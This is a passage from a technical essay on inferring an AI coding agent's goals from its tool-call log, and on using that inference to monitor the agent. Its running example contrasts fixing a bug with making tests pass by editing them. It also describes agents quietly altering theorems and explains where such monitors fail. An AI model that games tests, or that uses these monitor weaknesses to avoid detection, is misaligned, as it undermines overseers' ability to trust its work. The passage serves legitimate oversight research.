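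A faster way to handle mistakes is to build them into the action probabilities. *Probabilistic State-Dependent Grammars for Plan Recognition* (Pynadath and Wellman, 2013) models highway traffic with 14 plans, 7 actions and 15 features of the situation. An observer can see all the features except the driver's preferred speed, intended exit and aggressiveness. The model gives a small probability to overtaking at the exit instead of adding a variable for whether the driver has noticed it, because hidden variables make inference slow.

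This shortcut fails for anything that lasts, because the model draws each choice independently. If the coding agent misreads the date format once, it makes one bad edit, and a little noise in the action model can account for that. If it believes throughout the run that the month comes first, it will make the same mistake in every file, and the action model will treat each repetition as a new coincidence. Pynadath and Wellman therefore give lasting beliefs and preferences their own variables.

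### Goals above subgoals above actions

Bui, Venkatesh and West (2011), in *Policy Recognition in the Abstract Hidden Markov Model*, arrange goals and subgoals in layers, and call a plan at any layer a policy. One of their examples is a person walking through a building with eight rooms, two wings and four outside entrances. The top policy might be to leave by the west entrance. It selects a policy for crossing the present wing, which selects a policy for leaving the present room by a particular door, which selects single steps. Each policy consists of

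- the states in which it can start;
- the destination states in which it may stop;
- the probability β of stopping at each destination;
- the probability σ of selecting each lower policy in each state.

Two rules link one time slice to the next. A policy can end only if the policy below it has just ended, and it then ends with probability β. A policy that has not ended carries over unchanged, while one that has ended is replaced by a policy that the level above draws according to σ. Each layer also has a yes-or-no variable for whether its policy has ended, so the whole model is a DBN.

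Under goal A, the coding agent might select the subgoals "find the fault", then "repair it", then "check the repair". A subgoal can end in success or failure, and the model treats both alike, so it needs no special case for an agent that gives up looking for the fault and tries a rewrite.

The middle layer improves prediction. Two people at the same spot in a corridor may be heading for different doors, so their position alone does not determine their next steps. Bui and colleagues conclude that goal-directed behaviour is usually not Markovian in the visible state, because it also depends on the agent's current intermediate intentions.

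Layers also change how much repeated actions count as evidence. In the two-goal filter, every test edit multiplies the odds on goal B by six, so three in a row multiply them by 216, ignoring switches. Suppose instead that both goals can select the subgoal "rewrite the tests", that goal B does so six times as often, and that an agent with this subgoal edits tests at the same rate under either goal. The odds then rise sixfold when the subgoal begins and stay at that level, whether the agent makes three edits or thirty. Bui and colleagues prove more generally that, given a policy, its starting time and its starting state, the policies above it are independent of everything below it. An observer usually has to guess when a subgoal began, so in practice this independence is only approximate. Even so, a model without subgoals can assign far too much probability to one goal during a long piece of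 work.

Pynadath and Wellman express a similar hierarchy as a grammar. The plan *Drive* can expand into *Pass* followed by *Drive*, and *Pass* into a move left followed by a move right. The probability of each expansion depends on the current state. For example, a driver is unlikely to overtake just before the intended exit, although this is less unlikely if the driver is aggressive. Bui and colleagues say their own hierarchy corresponds to a grammar in which a plan can only end, or call a lower plan and then resume.

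Both models allow only one top-level plan at a time, but an agent with three bugs to fix may well alternate between them. *Intention Recognition for Partial-Order Plans Using Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, by Krauthausen and Hanebeck, handles such interleaving. It models shelf assembly, where the dowels must go in before the boards but many other steps can come in any order. A grammar would have to list every permitted order, and ten independent steps have more than 3.6 million orders but only 1,024 possible sets of finished steps. Their model instead stores the facts that determine which steps can come next, so it can also track a plan that the person interrupts and later resumes.

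### A fixed goal or one that can switch

Bui and colleagues assume that the top-level policy never ends, which amounts to assuming a single goal behind the whole log. This makes an observer slow to notice a change of goal. Suppose the coding agent reads 20 files and then starts editing tests. If the goal cannot change, the reads cut the odds on goal B from 1 in 19 to about 1 in 20 million, and the agent must make ten test edits in a row before the observer's belief in B passes one half. With the switching probabilities of the worked example, the belief in B never falls below about 0.018, and two test edits raise it above one half.

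*Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (Yin, Lu and Mou, 2025) measured this effect on simulated targets moving across a grid with obstacles. The goal had 45 possible values and a transition model like the one in the coding example. In 500 random trials, the target picked a new goal every 30 to 100 steps. A filter that assumed a fixed goal gave the true goal an average probability of 0.17, and one that allowed the goal to change gave it 0.31. The full method, which also estimates how directly the target heads for its goal, reached 0.34. Adding that estimate to the fixed-goal filter did not help (0.16), so most of the improvement came from allowing the goal to change.

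The targets in this test really did change goals, which favoured the switching model. What does an observer lose by allowing for switches that never happen? Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use a prior with a small and known cost. The probability of a switch at step t is 1/(t+1), so the probability of keeping one goal through the first t steps is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × t/(t+1) = 1/(t+1).

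If the agent has not switched goals after t steps, the model with the declining switching rate assigns its action log at least 1/(t+1) of the probability that a fixed-goal model would. The log-probability is therefore lower by at most log(t+1). A constant switching probability of 0.02 reduces the probability less in short runs but much more in long ones. The probability of no switch in 200 steps is about 1 in 57 with the constant rate and 1 in 201 with the declining one. Over 1,000 steps, the probabilities are about 1 in 600 million and 1 in 1,001, respectively.

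Orseau and colleagues tested the prior on a triangle that moves around a small grid with four coloured balloons. In one path, the triangle heads for the magenta balloon but turns towards the green one before arriving. The model that allows goal switching gave this path nearly 10²⁷ times the probability that the fixed-goal model did.

The declining rate makes goal switches less likely as a run goes on. Over 200 steps it implies about five switches on average, half of them in the first 16 steps, and by step 200 the chance of a switch is half a percent. This could suit a walker who hesitates before settling on a goal. It suits a coding agent less well if the agent tends to abandon the real fix late in a run, after many failed attempts. The earlier network in which the goal depends on whether the agent has met an obstacle is a better starting point for that case.

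### Five hidden states in 114,662 tool calls

In all these examples the modeller supplied the goals. Li and Wang (2026), in *AUTOSPEC*, fitted an HMM to the logs of real coding agents without specifying in advance what the hidden states should mean. They gave eight agents 159 Rust programs translated into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and asked them to prove that each program met its specification. Li and Wang sorted the agents' 114,662 tool calls into file reads, file writes, builds, queries to the Lean language server (a program that reports the state of a proof) and everything else.

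Li and Wang then fitted five hidden states to the pooled logs with the Baum-Welch algorithm, which alternates between smoothing the hidden states using the current probabilities and re-estimating the probabilities from the smoothed states. The fit gave these action probabilities, in percent, with one column for each hidden state. They named the states after their most frequent calls.

| Tool call | Read | Write | Write + read | Query | Query + read |
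|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File read | 94.4 | 11.1 | 22.3 | 3.5 | 14.6 |
| File write | <1 | 84.2 | 51.3 | <1 | 3.2 |
| Build | 1.9 | <1 | 17.3 | <1 | <1 |
| Server query | 1.9 | 3.7 | <1 | 94.7 | 81.6 |
| Other | 1.2 | <1 | 8.1 | <1 | <1 |

Li and Wang found that five was the largest number of states that stayed stable when they restarted the algorithm from different random values. Adding more states mostly split the query states further. The number therefore reflects what this algorithm could reliably extract from these logs, not how many intentions the agents had.

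Keeping the action probabilities fixed, Li and Wang fitted a separate transition model to each agent. These fitted significantly better than one shared transition model. The agents spent very different shares of their calls in each state, as these four examples show (in percent):

| Agent | Read | Write | Write + read | Query | Query + read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.4 | 26.8 | 18.7 | 2.8 | 35.3 |
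| GLM 5.3 | 53.0 | 4.2 | 20.8 | 16.9 | 5.1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 23.5 | 0.8 | 72.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Leanstral 1.5 | 35.3 | 1.9 | 5.8 | 54.0 | 2.9 |

Claude Opus 5.5 read for about five calls at a time, mostly near the start, and then alternated between editing and querying. GLM 5.3 often went from reading to querying and back without drafting anything. The write state lasted about one call in the agents that used it. The write + read state, a longer spell of drafting, lasted 15 to 31 calls in most agents, 48 in GPT-6 Sol and more than 400 in GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent had a budget of only 100 calls per program, so a figure above 400 means that GPT-5.6 Sol rarely stopped drafting once it had begun.

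These states are phases of work. All eight agents were instructed to do the same task, but the share of their calls in the read state ranged from 16 to 53 percent. Three of the five states are also mostly a single kind of action, with some noise.

A follow-up experiment suggests that how much an agent reads depends partly on what it knows. Li and Wang gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a guidance file that included a map of useful lemmas and had it retry the 142 programs it had failed. It solved 34 of them. In these runs it accessed 12 files per program from the main verification library, compared with 17 in its original successes. The comparison is rough because the programs were different, but the agent's task was the same.

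The HMM also could not have distinguished an honest proof from a dishonest one, because the log would record "write" whether the agent wrote a useful lemma or quietly changed the theorem into something easier. Li and Wang used a separate program to reject altered theorems. A model could still include phases as the layer below the goal, so that a long spell of drafting would not count as fresh evidence at every call. But an observer would need some logs from agents whose goals are known in another way to connect hidden states with goals.

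### When the true goal is missing from the list

Suppose the coding agent is collecting whatever information it can find in the repository, which is neither goal A nor goal B. It reads ten files in a row. Reading is twice as likely under A as under B, so the belief in A rises to about 98 percent, or above 99.9 percent if goals cannot switch. With fixed goals and a long log, the belief generally settles on the listed goal whose action probabilities are closest to the agent's behaviour, even if that goal is a poor match.

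The operator could add a catch-all entry for any other goal, but would have to give it action probabilities too. Making all four actions equally likely would not help in this case. Each read would have a probability of 0.25 under the catch-all and 0.40 under goal A, so the catch-all would become less probable relative to A with every file read.

A catch-all that learns as it goes does better. Let it give an action the probability (n + 1)/(t + 4), where t is the number of actions so far, n is the number of times the agent has taken this action, and 4 is the number of possible actions. The probability of ten reads in a row is then

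1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × … × 10/13 = 1/286,

compared with about 1/9,500 under goal A. If the goals are fixed and the operator starts with 0.90 on A, 0.05 on B and 0.05 on the catch-all, the ten reads raise the catch-all to 0.65. With equal action probabilities it would have fallen to 0.0005.

The learning catch-all does not indicate what the agent wants, and it may gain probability just because the action model is poor. A careful agent with goal A might read ten files before changing anything, and the catch-all would fit that behaviour equally well. A high probability on the catch-all is therefore a reason to look at the log, but it is not yet evidence of a bad goal.

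Another approach is to add specific goals as evidence arrives. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, tested this with a game in which an observer watches someone stack lettered blocks and guesses the word being spelled. The available blocks allowed between 145 and 807 English words, depending on the scenario. Their program is a particle filter in which each particle is a guessed word. After each move, it proposes a few new words that complete the letters stacked so far. It works out how someone spelling each new word would have acted from the start, weights the word by how well this explains the moves, and resamples old and new guesses together.

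If the stack reads "ink", the program may propose "pink" as the goal. If the player then puts a "t" on top of the "p", "pink" loses most of its weight, because that move would only make the word harder to spell. The program also divides a new word's weight by the probability of proposing it, so that words it is more likely to propose don't get too much weight.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the program's guesses with those of 100 people, using a measure of overlap where 1 means complete agreement. The program scored 0.33 to 0.36, exact inference over all the words scored 0.31, and word completion without the filtering scored 0.30 to 0.32. The overlap between different groups of people was 0.44. The program was about as accurate as exact inference, although it tracked far fewer words. The version closest to people kept only two guesses and, like people, held on to misleading early ideas.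 This similarity is a success for a model of human thinking, but a monitor would do better with more guesses.

If the list of goals is fixed, the monitor's operator needs to keep only the current belief. If a new goal can appear at step 150, the operator also needs the first 149 actions to score it.

The block game came with a dictionary, but no comparable list exists for agents' goals. Ying and colleagues have a language model write one. It reads a description of the situation and produces the possible goals, beliefs, rewards and costs, and a separate program then carries out the Bayesian inference. The results matched human judgments better than the answers of language models that reasoned about the scenes directly. But matching human judgments is not the same as finding an agent's true goal, and the descriptions in these experiments included what the agents might want. Given a description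 of a bug-fixing task, the model would readily list goal A, but someone would probably have to ask it for less innocent goals.

### When the system may have no goal

The agent may not be pursuing any goal. A coding agent might follow a simple rule, such as opening whichever file appears in the latest error message and changing the line listed there. If that file is a test, the agent edits the test, and a filter that includes only goals A and B will treat the edit as evidence for goal B.

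Orseau and colleagues propose adding hypotheses of this kind, which they call devices. They describe a device by how it responds to its inputs, and an agent by the function it tries to maximise. The distinction comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and concerns which description is more useful to an observer. For example, AlphaGo's policy network only maps board positions to moves, but "it wants to win at Go" is a much shorter description than the huge list of numbers needed to describe it mechanically.

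In the grid, a device's next move depends on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. The device model learns the move probabilities in each of the 24 possible contexts with the same formula as the learning catch-all. The agent model has four possible goals, one per balloon, and allows for some mistakes. Each model starts with a probability of one half.

When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favored the device explanation by hundreds of millions to one. They also favored it when the triangle turned at every wall. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favored the agent explanation by about 940 to 1. They still favored the agent explanation when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. Random moves fitted both models badly, and the device explanation ended with a probability of 0.92.

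This comparison depends on what the two lists behind it include. Avoiding walls was not one of the four goals, so the wall-following path was unlikely to be classified as an agent's. Whether goals could change also mattered for the path that turned from the magenta balloon to the green one. The comparison strongly favoured the agent explanation if goals could change, but favoured the device explanation by about 10¹² to 1 if the goal was fixed. A modeller who rules out goal changes may therefore conclude that a system has no goals.

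In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for goals in a language model's behaviour and internal activity. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, move towards a goal square in mazes shown to it in full as text. Its moves were less often optimal in larger and denser mazes. Rotating or reflecting the maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, as one would expect if the agent was really heading for the square.

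The agent also handled subgoals. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. It still nearly always reached the goal square. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. In the terms used here, this pull towards the key is more like a standing preference than a rival goal. An observer whose list of goals contained only "reach the square" and "collect the key" would have no good way to describe an agent that reaches the square but is slightly drawn to the key.

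The researchers then trained a small network to reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, where the model represented the agent, the goal and the walls. The reconstructed maps were correct for roughly 70 percent of cells. On average, 57.9 percent of the agent's suboptimal moves would have been optimal if its reconstructed map had been correct. Some of these matches must be coincidences, because in an open maze two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal. The maps also predicted the agent's moves slightly less well overall than the real mazes did, and simple interventions on single layers did not change its behaviour, so the agent may not use these maps to choose its moves.

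Even so, the result supports modeling goals and beliefs separately. The action log records the agent's wrong turn but not the mistaken map that led to it. Without a variable for the agent's beliefs, the filter would count such a turn as evidence against the agent's real goal.

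## How a goal makes some actions more likely than others

In the worked example, each test edit multiplied the odds on goal B (get the tests to pass by any means) by six, because the operator had given test edits a probability of 0.30 under goal B and 0.05 under goal A (fix the bug). The operator made up both numbers, but a monitor for a real agent needs the actual probabilities. The second of the five conditions is that the observer knows how probable each action is under each goal, in each situation the agent may meet.

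### The same action in different situations

Suppose that, just after the test run, the user tells the coding agent that the tests expect the wrong dates and asks it to correct them. An agent with goal A is now about as likely to edit the tests as an agent with goal B, say with probability 0.30. The next two test edits are therefore not evidence for either goal. The belief in goal B still rises from 0.051 to 0.065 and then 0.077, but only because of the transition model. Without the user's message, the same two edits raised it to 0.293 and then 0.698.

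In the network, the action therefore needs a second arrow, from a node for the visible situation. The filter hardly changes, because the observer can see the situation and only has to look up the matching column of probabilities. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe draw this structure as a two-timeslice network, in which each action depends on the agent's goal, its current state and its environment. They also describe an experiment in which infants seem to reason in this way. An adult lit up a box by pressing it with her forehead. A week later, most infants who had seen her do this with her hands free copied the head press, while most who had seen her do it while holding a blanket around herself used their hands. The blanket explained why she used her head, so those infants had no reason to think the head press was part of her goal.

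Adding the situation makes the table much larger. Ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether a test is failing or whether the agent has opened the source file, give 1,024 possible situations. With two goals and four actions, the table needs 1,024 × 2 × 3 = 6,144 probabilities, because the fourth action's probability is one minus the sum of the other three. That is too many to set by hand, so the observer needs either a rule that generates them or data to estimate them from.

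### Noisily rational choice

Inverse planning derives the probability of each action from the goal. The observer works out how an agent with each possible goal ought to act, allows for some mistakes, and then uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the actions.

For a given goal, let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in situation s. This is the expected value of the situation that results, minus the cost of the action. If the only cost is the number of actions, Q is minus the number still needed to reach the goal, counting this one. A noisily rational agent, also called Boltzmann-rational, chooses action a with probability

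P(a | s, goal) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions b. With β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it takes the best action more and more reliably.

Say a test has just failed, and the coding agent can read another file, edit the source or edit the test. Under goal A, finishing takes 5 actions if it reads first, 4 if it edits the source, and 7 if it edits the test, because it will later have to undo that edit. Under goal B the numbers are 5, 4 and 2. The formula then gives these probabilities for editing the test:

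| β | Under goal A | Under goal B | Ratio, B to A | Belief in B after the edit, starting from 0.065 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 1.4 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.63 | 5.2 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 24 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.98 | 450 | 0.97 |

Depending on β, one edit can barely change the observer's beliefs about the agent's goal or make the observer nearly certain of it. The right β also depends on the units of Q. If the operator counted minutes instead of actions, and each action took two minutes, every Q would double and β would have to be halved to give the same probabilities.

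*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested whether people judge goals in this way. Participants watched a dot move through a simple maze with three marked objects and rated how likely the dot was to be heading for each. The researchers compared these ratings with four models, all of which used the formula above. The first model assumed a single fixed goal, the second allowed the goal to change after any move, the third allowed a subgoal on the way to the final goal, and the fourth used only the dot's latest move.

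The three experiments had 16, 16 and 23 participants and correspond roughly to filtering, smoothing and prediction. Participants judged the dot's present goal in the first, its goal at an earlier point in the second, and the path it would take from a new starting place in the third. The table gives the correlation between each model and the participants' average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

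| Model | Present goal | Earlier goal | New path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

A model that used only the latest move did nearly as well as the changing-goal model in the first two experiments, because on most paths the latest move pointed to the right object. The two models made different predictions when a wall had a gap in it. A dot that went around such a wall was probably not heading for the object just behind the gap, since it would have gone through. People still took this into account several moves later, when the latest moves fit both objects equally well. If the wall was solid, they could infer nothing from the same detour. When the dot turned towards the object behind the gap, people quickly changed their minds, as the changing-goal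 model predicts.

The best value of β in the first experiment was 0.5 for the fixed-goal model, 2 for the changing-goal model and 2.5 for the subgoal model. The fixed-goal model can only explain a detour as a mistake, so it fitted best with a low β, which describes an agent that often makes mistakes. An operator who fits β to real logs with too simple a set of goals can expect a low value for the same reason, and each action will then change the filter's estimate of the goal only slightly.

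These results are strong evidence of how people interpret movement, but much weaker evidence that the interpretation is correct, because the researchers designed the paths and measured agreement with human judgment. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may be unusually good at walking through a simple space and at judging that kind of movement.

The formula also requires Q for every action under every goal, so the observer must solve the task once per goal. In a small maze, a program can calculate the distance to each object from every square. For an agent fixing a bug in a large repository, the observer would have to know roughly how many steps remain, which is often what the agent is trying to find out. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* is one of several works that treat this reliance on hand-made models as a weakness.

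 The paper (2026) adds that inference can get worse when real behaviour violates the assumptions in those models.

### Agents that plan a few steps at a time

A noisily rational agent knows the best route and sometimes strays from it at random. Real agents more often go wrong because they haven't thought far enough ahead. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, put the mistakes into the planning instead of the individual actions. Their simulated agent works as follows:

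- It draws a random search budget, which limits how many future states it can examine.
- It searches for a route to its goal, usually exploring the states that look cheapest first, but with some randomness.
- When the budget runs out, it adopts a partial plan leading to the state it has just reached in the search.
- It carries out this plan without further thought, and plans again when the plan ends or something unexpected happens.

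The observer's algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, is a particle filter. Each particle contains a possible goal and a partial plan for reaching it. When a new observation arrives, the algorithm extends only the plans that have run out, so the observer never has to solve the whole task for every goal in advance. Whenever it resamples, the algorithm also tries replacing some particles' goals or plans, using either a new goal that seems close to the agent's present state or a new plan that starts where the old one stopped matching the observations.

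One test used a maze in which an agent needs keys to open doors and collect one of three gems. In one run, the agent picked up a key, found that it needed another and went back for it. In a second run, it used its only key on the first door and could never reach its gem. The algorithm identified the right gem in both runs. Over ten such paths, the probabilities it assigned to the gems correlated at 0.89 with the average judgments of eight people, compared with 0.51 for a method based on noisily rational choice. That method was slow to update when the agent turned back, because it assumes random noise in the agent's actions, which makes undoing a previous step fairly probable.

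The researchers also measured how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of a run. The comparison method, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, computes a noisily rational policy for each goal beforehand. An idealised version had access to the paths in advance.

| Task | Possible goals | Inverse plan search | Comparison method | Comparison method, paths known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
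| Taxi | 3 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Spelling with blocks | 5 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Attacks on servers | 20 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The server task is the closest to monitoring a software agent. It has about 10³⁰ states, and the standard baseline did no better than chance after five hours of preparation. Inverse plan search needed about six minutes. In the taxi task, which has only 125 states, solving everything in advance worked better.

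Simulated agents produced all these runs, and the imperfect ones followed the planning model that the observer assumed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore also tested agents that did not match the observer's assumptions. Accuracy on paths from five people was 0.79 in the gem maze and 0.73 in the spelling task. It fell to 0.43 in the spelling task when simulated agents used a much cruder estimate of their distance from the goal, although these agents' behaviour was also more random and so harder to interpret.

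A coding agent that tries a repair, sees it fail and returns to an earlier file is more like these planners than like a walker who stumbles at random. But the algorithm needs a formal description of what each action requires and changes. Someone could write a rough description for a repository, with facts such as "the agent has located the fault" and "the tests pass", but the results would depend on how well those facts described the work.

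### Asking a language model

A language model can supply the probabilities without a formal description of the task. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) give a language model the situation and one hypothesis about what an agent wants, and ask it how likely each possible action would be. They repeat this for every hypothesis, then use ordinary code to apply Bayes' rule to the action the agent takes.

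In the first study, an agent walks past a Chinese restaurant towards a Japanese one, gets close enough to see whether it is open, and then goes back to eat Chinese food. If the Japanese restaurant is closed, the agent probably likes Japanese food best and Chinese food second. If it is open, the walk fits no clear preference. The method compared 20 hypotheses, using GPT-4o for the probabilities. It gave the ranking with Japanese food first and Chinese food second a probability of 48.4 percent when the Japanese restaurant was closed and 0.3 percent when it was open. For the closed restaurant, asking GPT-4o directly for the probability of each hypothesis gave the same ranking 1.2 percent, and asking it to reason step by step raised this to 11.9 percent.

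A second study used ten such walks and seven language models. The researchers compared the answers with an exact calculation for an agent that takes the most efficient path 99 percent of the time. The correlation was 0.94 with GPT-4o and 0.55 with the weakest language model. None of the direct-prompting baselines had a significant correlation. Leaving the arithmetic to ordinary code helped some of the smaller language models most.

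On 300 harder questions about people looking for things in an apartment, the method with GPT-4 answered 67.5 percent correctly, compared with 34 percent for GPT-4 alone and 74 percent for human participants. When the person in the story had a false belief about an object's location, the method scored only 46.6 percent, compared with 76.7 percent for human participants. A coding agent that is wrong about its own code would pose the same difficulty. These language models are now old, so the scores matter less than the improvement from splitting the problem into parts.

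*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach for a robot that builds a block structure with a human partner. The robot isn't told which of four pictures the partner is trying to match. A language model predicts what the partner would do for each picture and compares these predictions with the partner's actual moves. In a pilot with five people, the average belief in the right picture rose after each of two updates. Pairs took 5.2 steps on average, compared with 6.4 when the robot didn't estimate the goal, but with five participants this difference may be due to chance.

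Neither paper checked whether actions that the language model gives a 30 percent probability happen about 30 percent of the time. A filter needs these probabilities to be accurate because it multiplies the ratios from hundreds of actions, which can compound small errors.

### Asking for programs

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes ROTE, a method that uses a language model to write programs instead of give probabilities. The model is given an agent's recent actions and writes up to 30 short Python programs that might have produced them. Each program predicts one action at every step. ROTE gives that action a high probability and divides the small remainder among the other actions. It then weights the programs by Bayes' rule and combines their predictions.

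The researchers tested ROTE on scripted agents in a grid world, on ten people acting out the same scripts, and on language-model agents doing chores in a simulated house. In the grid world, ROTE had to predict about ten moves ahead. For the household agents, it had to predict which of 19 tools the agent would use next. The table shows each method's best accuracy across three small language models.

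| Method | Scripted agents | People | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROTE | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Asking for the next action directly | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Automated inverse planning | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

The household result is unusually relevant because it concerns the tool calls of language-model agents. Its comparison with inverse planning is less informative, because the inverse-planning program scored exactly zero with two of the three language models in every setting. This suggests it was not working properly with them.

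ROTE predicts actions without naming a goal, so a monitor would need an extra step. The operator could ask for some programs that pursue goal A and others that pursue goal B, then average the predictions within each group. Some caution is warranted because ROTE did best on repetitive routines, and people were still better than ROTE at predicting goal-directed behaviour, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

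### Counting actions in labelled logs

If the operator has logs from agents whose goals are known, the simplest way to estimate an action's probability under each goal is to count how often it occurs. If 100 of 2,000 actions under goal A are test edits, the estimated probability of a test edit under that goal is 0.05. Counting requires no assumptions about rationality, and the counts reflect the monitored agent's own habits, but they can go out of date when its developer updates the model.

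Estimating the rate of a rare action takes a lot of data. If the true rate of test edits is 0.05, a log of 100 actions will usually contain between one and nine of them. If the rate under goal B is 0.30, the estimated ratio of the two rates could be anything from about 3 to 30. With 2,000 actions, it would usually be between 5 and 7.5. These ranges assume that actions are independent. Edits tend to come in bursts, so the operator would need more data than this. Dividing the actions among 1,024 situations would leave most situations with almost no data, so the operator would have to merge similar ones or train a model that generalises across them.

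Jha and colleagues trained a neural network as one of their baselines, using about 900 recorded runs of the same ten scripts it was later tested on. ROTE, which used only the current run, was significantly more accurate, and it also did better when the agent moved to a new environment. For the household agents, they fine-tuned a language model on recorded actions, and ROTE again did better.

The labels could come from sandbox runs, hidden tests or human reviewers. In a sandbox, the operator can instruct the agent to pursue goal A in some runs and goal B in others, much as Jha and colleagues told people which script to act out. The operator then knows the goal, but an agent told to cheat may do so more openly than one that starts cheating on its own. Hidden tests can label spontaneous behaviour, since code that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones may come from an agent with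 goal B. However, it may also come from an honest agent that made a mistake, and the label doesn't show when the goal changed. Human reviewers could mark individual steps, but if they judge from the same log as the filter, the filter will learn to reproduce their guesses.

### Language-model agents may not be noisily rational

None of the experiments above used a coding agent. Baker and colleagues studied people watching dots. Inverse plan search was tested mostly on simulated planners, and the robot study had five participants. Apart from the household agents, the only language-model agent was Gelpí and colleagues' fictional office worker, who chose meals in four scenes. It is therefore unclear whether an action model based on noisy rationality suits the agents an operator would want to monitor.

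Two papers give reasons to doubt it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a mainly theoretical paper, notes that a language model can rank the same options differently under different prompts. Making the prompt part of the situation helps only if the operator knows how the agent behaves under that prompt. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that the random sampling of a language model's output does not fit strict maximisation of expected utility. It proposes that such an agent is better described as picking one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and then acting sensibly on it. A coding agent of this kind might guess early that the tests are wrong and then edit five of them. The simple filter would overcount those edits, just as it overcounts edits within a single subgoal.

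Other results are more encouraging. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that language models' choices about contracts that could make or lose money approximately fitted a utility function that rises with profit, given each model's own estimate of its chances of success. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) used choices in a team-forming game to estimate a number like β, at about 6.7 for GPT-4 and 4.5 for Llama-3. Those values are specific to that game's payoffs and can't be used for a coding task.

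Rational choice can also be hard to recognise from outside. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) notes that the same choice fits different preferences if the agent's beliefs differ. For example, an agent with goal A will edit a test if it believes the test is wrong. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes testing whether a language model's stated beliefs fit its actions. The method uses a broad class of nearly rational behaviour that includes the exponential formula as a special case.

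### What a wrong action model does to the belief

Random mistakes matter less than systematic ones. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a short-sighted agent in a grid world heads for a poor reward nearby because it can't see a better one further away. An observer who assumes noisy rationality concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good. In the paper's simulations, using the wrong model of an agent's irrationality harmed reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did.

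Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small, adversarially chosen error in the behaviour model can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. They also give conditions under which the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the behaviour model. Under those conditions, a better behaviour model leads to better inferences.

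The filter can wrongly favour goal B when an honest coding agent works on a project with many faulty tests. Suppose goals never change, and the agent edits tests more often than the 5 percent assumed in the model, while its other actions keep their usual proportions. If test edits make up more than about 17 percent of its actions, the odds on goal B tend to rise. At 20 percent, 100 actions typically move the odds from 19 to 1 against goal B to about 23 to 1 in favour. More data makes this worse, because the error accumulates with each action. Allowing goals to change in the model limits this accumulation, but the probability of goal B would still rise after every burst of test edits.

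One remedy is to weaken the action model, as Kohaut and colleagues did with their trust ratio for ships. If the operator averages each probability with 0.25, the value for a random choice among four actions, a test edit has probability 0.15 under goal A and 0.275 under goal B, and the ratio between them drops from 6 to 1.8. For the honest agent with 20 percent test edits, the odds on goal B now fall by about 3 percent per action on average, so evidence no longer accumulates against it. But evidence against an agent that really has goal B also accumulates only about a quarter as fast.

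The operator can also check the action model before relying on it. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that if noisy rationality can't explain people's behaviour when their reward is known, it can't recover the reward from behaviour alone. For a coding agent, the operator can run this check by giving the agent a known goal in a sandbox and seeing whether the action model predicts what it does.

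## When different goals leave the same log

Suppose the test files in the coding agent's repository are read-only, so the quickest way to make the tests pass may be to fix the bug. In that case, an agent with goal B (get the tests to pass by any means) would choose each action with the same probability as an agent with goal A (fix the bug), and every action would multiply the odds by one. The filter's belief in B would still rise from 0.05 to 0.13 after ten actions, because the transition model moves it toward a long-run share of one in six, which doesn't depend on what this agent does.

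The third of the five conditions, that different goals leave different logs, rules out this case.

### Evidence per action

How quickly a log separates two goals depends on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their action probabilities. This is the relative entropy from the Boyen-Koller bound under its more common name:

D(B‖A) = Σ P(a | B) · ln[P(a | B) / P(a | A)],

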